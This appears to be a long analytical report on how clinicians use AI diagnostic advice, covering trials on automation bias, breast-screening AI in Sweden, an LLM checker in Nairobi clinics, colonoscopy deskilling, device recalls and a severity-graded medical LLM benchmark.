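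Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group graded the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

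| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were highly statistically significant, but they are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their accuracy on the leading diagnosis fell by roughly 29 to 37 points where the advice was wrong, though they would still have been right in more than half of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the LLM, so some physicians probably never saw the planted errors, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

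The 14-point loss does not measure the harm an LLM would do in a clinic, where far fewer than half of its recommendations might be wrong. If it were wrong in 8% of cases and physicians lost 29 to 37 points of accuracy in those cases, the average loss would be two or three points compared with a perfect LLM. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with a fallible LLM do worse than physicians without one.

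### Would any wrong advice have the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have this effect on physicians, not just errors from AI. Qazi and colleagues' trial did not test this, because nobody in it received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, but other experiments have varied the source of the information.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians advice written by people but told them that some of it came from AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced the physicians' accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

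In Sossavi and colleagues' French experiment, when the first reading was wrong, radiologists' odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than another radiologist. Telling radiologists that the first reader was an AI also raised the share of cases in which they corrected it, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The kind of mistake the AI made may explain part of the twofold difference. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses, so an AI's users will seem more vigilant if its mistakes are obvious.

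In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from AI than when they thought it came from a radiologist. Even so, none of these results suggests that clinicians are especially gullible about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that an LLM's fluent, confident prose may make its errors more persuasive, but found no studies that had tested this directly.

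Another part of the objection is that some physicians would have made the same mistake without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides a rough estimate of how many. Physicians followed a wrong AI suggestion 29 of 51 times (57%), while those who had not seen it made the same error 19 of 47 times (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 36 percentage points. Perhaps 20 of the 29 errors would have happened anyway, but an observer who saw only the first group would have blamed automation bias for all of them.

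Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be right that the effect is not unique to AI, so a fair baseline would compare an AI adviser with the advice clinicians already get, including bad advice from colleagues. The effect can still do harm, because software can give an opinion on every case, while a colleague gives one only on the occasional difficult case. Software can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

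### Warning clinicians about errors

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians in Pakistan from being misled by wrong AI advice, and the same research group later tested warning signals in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. A warning can make clinicians more sceptical of all advice or help them identify wrong advice, but only the second effect reliably reduces errors. Suppose a general warning in the worked example cut acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 50% but led clinicians to wrongly override 7% of correct advice instead of 5%. The team's error rate would rise from 10.2% to 10.4%.

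Clinicians find it hard to tell when an AI's advice is wrong. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a Japanese study of 20 physicians, half of whom had to judge in each case whether to trust the AI. They judged correctly 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly, compared with 20.8% of the cases they misjudged. Overall, their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of the other half (41.5% against 46%), though a study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

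More encouragingly, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 university students sorting invented tissue samples by colour. Making it easier to check AI output might also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra work, which is likely to be a problem in a busy clinic.

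### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 study in which 50 American physicians were given up to six written cases each. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

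The physicians may never have seen the right answers, so they did not necessarily ignore them. They wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt that GPT-4 received when working alone. The score also covered the quality of the reasoning, not just the number of correct diagnoses. The trial shows that access to an accurate LLM does not guarantee accurate physicians, but it does not establish how much of the gap came from under-reliance.

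Endoscopy provides more direct evidence that clinicians reject correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis. They were right in about 74% of cases overall, so these cases made up more than half of their errors. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI agreed with. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Experience may therefore protect clinicians from an AI's errors but make them worse at using its correct answers.

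*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how radiologists respond to an AI's warnings. It covers 54,991 women in a Swedish breast-screening trial. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the women's mammograms independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

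| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a colleague as one flagged only by the AI, yet the women they recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a colleague's flag. They also seem to have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, 351 of the 360 women recalled did not have cancer.

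The 22% overstates how good the AI's flags were. The radiologists recalled only the most suspicious 4.6% of these women, and a stricter selection will usually contain a higher share of cancers. It is fairer to divide by everyone flagged. By that measure, the AI's flags were still more often correct: 1.0% of the women flagged only by the AI turned out to have cancer, compared with 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist. The AI's figure would be higher if any of the 1,800 women whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed had cancer, but Dembrower's team did not yet know how many did when the results appeared. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the team also acknowledged that the radiologists may not have distrusted the AI at all, since the signs it flagged may have been harder for them to see.

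*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) counted the cancers that specialists dismissed after an AI had flagged them. The British study used old mammograms from 50,000 women and 39 months of follow-up records. An AI system made by Google replaced the second reader, and pairs of specialists settled the disputed cases. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Screening had originally found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found before the next screening round and 52 at that round, so following the AI could have led to most of them being found earlier.

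Some of these dismissals were reasonable, even though the women had cancer. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. In the other 48 it had marked at least one cancer correctly, though in 20 of those it had also marked other places.

Overruling the AI also spared many women an unnecessary recall. If the hospitals had recalled every woman flagged by either the AI or the first reader, sensitivity would have been 65.4% and specificity 88.2%. After the specialists' review, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity was 96.8%. The review therefore removed about 3,900 false alarms but also about 117 correct recalls, a ratio of 33 to 1. In another screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers recalled only 55 of the 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged for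 an extra look, and 11 had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flags after checking the women's earlier mammograms.

Under-reliance in screening thus results partly from clinicians removing false alarms. The formula for team error doesn't show this because it counts all errors alike, so a hospital should apply it separately to sick and well patients. Among the sick, *r* is the share of the AI's correct warnings that clinicians dismiss, and among the well, 1 − *w* is the share of its false alarms that they catch. Clinicians who become more willing to dismiss warnings will usually increase both.

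### Can a more accurate AI lead to more errors?

If people check an AI less carefully as it improves, a better system could in theory produce worse results. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* tested this idea with the simulation described earlier, which gave different accuracy requirements for novices and experienced staff. Its author, Hiroyuki Tajima, found no "dangerous middle" where a moderately accurate AI does the most harm. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90%, the predicted error rate for novices on complex tasks fell from 41% to 26% to 9%.

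The behavioural data behind this result came from 3,502 people recruited online, who used an algorithm to predict whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Tajima pooled three experiments and estimated that people's reliance on the algorithm rose by about two percentage points for every ten-point rise in its accuracy. Even this small increase is probably an overestimate, because the experiments analysed separately gave increases of only 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6 points. The pooled estimate is higher than all three, so it must partly reflect differences between the experiments.

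Tajima assumed the rest. He assumed that reliance rises in a straight line, that experience reduces it and complexity increases it by amounts he chose, and that clinicians who depart from the AI's advice are always right. The predicted error rate is therefore reliance multiplied by the AI's error rate. A better AI can then cause more errors only if reliance grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls. If the AI's error rate halves, reliance would have to more than double, which is impossible when people already follow the AI more than half the time. Tajima thus finds no dangerous middle mainly because reliance starts high and accuracy has little effect on it.

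Small improvements in AI accuracy are riskier. Suppose the AI in the worked example improves from an 8% error rate to 7%, but clinicians trust it more and accept 90% of its wrong advice instead of 70%. Accepted errors rise from 56 to 63 per 1,000 patients, and team error rises from 10.2% to about 11%. But more trusting clinicians would probably also reject less of its correct advice. If they rejected 3% of it instead of 5%, team error would instead fall to 9.1%.

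In one experiment, radiologists trusted a more accurate AI system more, and their results improved. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* describes a South Korean study in which 30 readers examined 120 chest X-rays alone and then with one of two AI systems, without knowing that the systems differed in accuracy. Readers with the more accurate system changed their minds more often. Their sensitivity rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%, while readers with the less accurate system did not improve. Neither this experiment nor the speed-dating data can show how watchful clinicians remain after years of using a system that is almost always right.

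Tajima also dropped the assumption that clinicians are always right when they overrule the AI. If experienced staff doing simple tasks were right 80% of the time on their own, the team would be wrong in at least 8.6% of cases even with a perfect AI. This minimum is probably too high, because clinicians in the model overrule right and wrong advice equally often, whereas real clinicians can partly tell the two apart. But team error has some minimum wherever clinicians overrule correct advice, and in the worked example it is 5%. A hospital that wanted team error below 10% would need an AI that was wrong in fewer than 7.7% of cases. One that wanted it below 5% would have to change how its clinicians use the advice, or let the AI decide some cases alone, because a better AI would not be enough.

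## Results from trials and deployed systems

In experiments on AI advice, researchers select the cases and often plant errors among them. A trial in ordinary care compares patients whose clinic or clinician uses the AI with patients whose clinic or clinician does not. The baseline is existing practice, including its second readers, time pressure and safety checks. Such a trial can show whether adding AI leaves patients better or worse off, but not how accurate the AI or the clinicians would be alone.

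### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of this kind is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Swedish cancer organisations and the government funded the trial.

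In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. Because a radiologist looked at every mammogram, the trial did not test AI working alone.

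| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier interim analysis, of the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

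A higher detection rate does not prove that a programme misses less disease. The rate includes only the cancers that radiologists found, and some of those grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. Finding more of these slow-growing cancers would raise the rate without helping anyone.

Interval cancers are better evidence of missed disease. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are diagnosed regardless of how the radiologists or the software read the mammogram, so counting them also avoids relying on expert opinion as the reference standard.

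About 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had an interval cancer. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but they did not show that it reduces interval cancers. If the true rate were 18% higher, AI would lead to about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

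The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because roughly two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Even if both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the extra cancers found with AI would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

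Screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers might have surfaced at a later screening, after the trial's follow-up, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Both findings are encouraging, but later screening rounds would better show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

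Some interval cancers are not the result of a radiologist's mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. If the same split applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI would have been visible to a radiologist looking back. Preventing 11 would then be a substantial improvement, and no radiologist could meet a rule that allowed no interval cancers.

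The trial's result applies to the version of the software it used, which developers have since updated. On past mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. The update made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but apparently not those they miss.

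### An LLM that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

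*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. To count errors, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had used AI rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff were co-authors.

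For the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to promote it, and those clinicians left serious problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. From March, Penda appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to encourage the others, offered individual coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

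| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Encouragement probably helped, but it may not account for the whole improvement. During the first month, Penda found that alerts were arriving too slowly in busy clinics and rewrote the software to speed them up. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

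These reductions start from a high error rate. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages in the table, these figures imply that clinicians without AI made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. Singh and colleagues reviewed charts from American primary care and put the diagnostic error rate at 2.4% of visits. Patients and staff differ between the two countries, and the studies also define errors differently. For example, the physicians rating Penda's records could mark a clinician down for omitting a relevant second diagnosis. An AI system that made diagnostic errors in 20% of visits would do better than the 35% baseline but would err about eight times as often as the 2.4% baseline.

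The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Because they did not know who had used AI, this is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups. A bigger concern is that the physicians judged only what clinicians wrote down. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians with AI also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

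The tool missed many errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its final verdict on the diagnosis was green, so a green verdict did not reliably confirm that the clinician's diagnosis was right.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had access to AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

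### Why better records did not mean healthier patients

A second study at Penda was designed to measure effects on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a nearly identical tool between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Its authors included Penda staff but no OpenAI staff.

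Experts again rated the records, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when clinicians had AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw number was slightly higher with AI.

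These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because most errors in the records did not lead to treatment failure. If AI prevented 13% of failures, about the same as the reduction in treatment errors in the earlier study, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. That would be 12 fewer in a group of this size, a difference that chance could easily hide. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

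The trial's evidence that the tool is no worse than existing care is stronger than its evidence that the tool is better. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. However, they did not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

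The control group may also have learned from AI. The trial began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some control clinicians may have used the tool shortly before. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. If that learning lasted, the control group performed better than clinicians who had never used AI, and the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

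### When the human baseline moves

Using AI could also make clinicians worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights polyps during colonoscopy, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

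| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. A researcher who had only the last two rows, without the first, might conclude that AI improves detection, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because using AI had made the endoscopists in the control group perform worse.

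Whether this AI-assisted service appears to match human performance therefore depends on the baseline. With the same software and the same doctors, it falls short of the 28.4% measured before AI was introduced but exceeds the 22.4% measured afterwards. A baseline measured only before AI is introduced may not describe how those clinicians would perform if the software failed a year later, while one measured only afterwards may set the standard too low.

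There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The heavier workload may have left endoscopists rushed or tired. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead.

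The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But they had no record of inspection times, which might have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying. Detection with AI was also below the earlier rate, as we would expect if workload or a change in patients had reduced detection generally.

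The additional adenomas missed may not have been the most dangerous ones. Colonoscopies found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards with the software off.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

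| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI. The study cannot rule out a modest loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, because the data are compatible with a fall of about five points after they stopped using AI. It also measured something different from the Polish study, whose endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

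The Polish study is weak evidence that AI erodes skill, but it shows that detection rates at the same centres can change by six percentage points within months. Whether the cause was AI, workload or a different mix of patients, a hospital that compares this year's AI with a human error rate from several years ago could reach the wrong conclusion. It would need to measure its clinicians' error rate again, preferably on similar patients and with the AI switched off.

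Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning clinicians rather than patients to the AI and control groups. Penda did this, although its control clinicians may have used the tool before. MASAI assigned the women being screened, so if the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, using AI for some women could have affected how they read the others.

### Recalls and reports of harm

A device can reach the US market without a trial like MASAI, so much of what regulators know about AI in use comes from recalls and reports of harm. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from use. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device.

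Recalls so soon after authorisation suggest that earlier testing missed some problems, but they do not give hospitals an error rate to compare with their clinicians'. The count does not include how many patients each device was used on or how many it harmed, and a manufacturer can recall a product for a fault unrelated to its AI. A device can also make many mistakes without being recalled, especially if its accuracy declines gradually.

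The TruDi Navigation System shows how hard it is to interpret reports of harm. Surgeons use it to see where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Tom's Hardware, which summarises the Reuters investigation, the system had eight reported malfunctions in its first three years on the market. After its manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI, reported malfunctions and adverse events rose to at least 100. The reported injuries included leaks of the fluid that surrounds the brain.

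Some patients sued, but Reuters could not independently verify their allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and the alleged injuries.

The rise from eight reports to 100 justifies an investigation, but it does not establish that AI made the device more dangerous. If surgeons had used TruDi 12 times as often after the change, reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Media attention and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored. Investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change to calculate a rate, and they would need to know what the AI displayed during each operation to judge it.

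Underreporting makes errors look rarer than they are. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during Korom and colleagues' study of nearly 40,000 visits, while the physicians' ratings imply diagnostic errors in more than 10,000 of those visits. Most of these errors were presumably too minor to prompt a safety report, but the gap shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence of accuracy.

Some AI errors are especially unlikely to be reported. A surgeon will usually notice a serious injury during an operation. But if software wrongly gives a scan low priority or fails to mark a tumour, staff may learn of the problem only when the patient returns months later, and may never connect it with the software. Reports of harm are therefore more useful for discovering how a device can fail than for estimating how often it does.

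### Checking an algorithm after a hospital adopts it

Hospitals could fill some of these gaps by checking the software on their own patients. In 2024 Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said they needed to do this continuously, but that there was "not a single health system in the U.S. that can do that now", according to HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*. He thought some bad algorithms were probably already in use.

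Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) quotes a more cautious version, in which Califf said he did not know of any US health system capable of the necessary validation. This was one well-placed official's impression, and some hospitals may have improved since. The FDA would struggle to do the validation for them. According to the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, the agency has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand its monitoring significantly. In *JAMA*, Angus (2025) argued that whether AI improves health for everyone will depend heavily on building a system for learning quickly and reliably how these tools affect patients.

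To validate an algorithm in use, a hospital needs to know what the software recommended, what the clinician did and what was wrong with the patient. Penda recorded the first two for every visit in its study. For clinicians in the control group, it ran AI Consult in what it calls shadow mode, logging the alerts without showing them. A hospital could use shadow mode to compare new software with its own clinicians on the same patients before anyone relied on the software. It would still need follow-up or independent review to find out whether the software or the clinicians were right. MASAI, for example, needed about two years of follow-up to count interval cancers.

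Running a tool in shadow mode can also leave patients exposed to harm. During Korom and colleagues' study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician in the control group. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Penda's reviewers concluded that acting on them might have prevented the death. An infant in the AI group also died after the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and the reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

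## Which mistakes do most harm

Most of the diagnostic errors at the Nairobi clinics seem to have done little damage, but acting on the tool's alerts might have saved one patient's life. An error rate counts minor and fatal mistakes equally, so an AI system that makes fewer but worse mistakes than clinicians can lower the error rate and still do more harm.

In this invented example, a clinician and an AI system each assess 1,000 patients.

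| | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 40 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 60 |
| Harm if a severe error counts 3 times as much as a minor one | 120 | 100 |
| Harm if it counts 5 times as much | 140 | 140 |
| Harm if it counts 24 times as much | 330 | 520 |

The clinician makes 90 minor errors and 10 severe ones, while the AI makes 40 minor errors and 20 severe ones. If a severe error does *w* times as much harm as a minor one, the clinician's total harm is 90 + 10*w* and the AI's is 40 + 20*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 5, and the AI does more harm when *w* is higher. Whether 5 is a high weight depends on the errors. Almost anyone would say that missing a heart attack is more than five times as bad as ordering a needless blood test, but the answer is less obvious if the minor error is a needless biopsy and the severe one is a delay in finding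 a slow-growing cancer.

Severe errors are also harder to measure because they are rarer. If researchers observed these numbers in two separate groups of 1,000 patients, the AI's lower total would be highly statistically significant. Its excess of severe errors would not be significant, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 fewer to 21 more. The researchers could truthfully report that the AI made significantly fewer errors, with no significant difference in severe ones, even if the AI was the more dangerous of the two.

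### A benchmark that grades errors by severity

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) presents a test of LLMs' medical advice that grades each error by the harm it could do. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. Physicians chose 100 of these, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect patients' identities. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which produced another 1,000 versions.

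To decide what counted as an error, the researchers asked eight LLMs for good and bad responses to each case. Physicians condensed the suggestions into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9.

| Physicians' rating | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 (appropriate) | Leaving it out | Mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9 |
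| 4, 5 or 6 (uncertain) | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 (inappropriate) | Recommending it | Mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

Leaving out something the patient needed is an error of omission, and recommending something harmful is an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, so if two gave an action a 9 and the third an 8, omitting it was a moderate error.

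In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, and it was graded as having no errors. The answer from Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro was to go ahead cautiously, with other drugs beforehand and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, although it might look reasonable to a non-specialist doctor.

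One study tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases in which following the advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The best system's rate was 92% lower and the worst system's was about a third lower, so any of them would probably be better than no advice. But most of these patients already had a doctor, who would presumably have done something while waiting for the specialist, so that doctor's own plan is a more realistic baseline.

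### How far to trust the NOHARM figures

An LLM grader compares each answer strictly with the list of rated actions, so it often records an omission when an answer implies an action without spelling it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that if a clinician follows such advice as if it were complete, it may be fairer to blame the clinician than the LLM that gave it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist replying to a colleague might also leave out.

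Strict grading inflates the number of omissions, and probably the rate of severe harm too. Requiring unanimous ratings lowers that rate, because it downgrades some errors that two out of three physicians considered severe. Wu and colleagues say their percentages describe this set of cases, not how often patients would be harmed.

A system that gets one version of a case wrong tends to get the others wrong too. Judging by the clustering that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 versions contain only about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases, so small gaps between systems may be due to chance.

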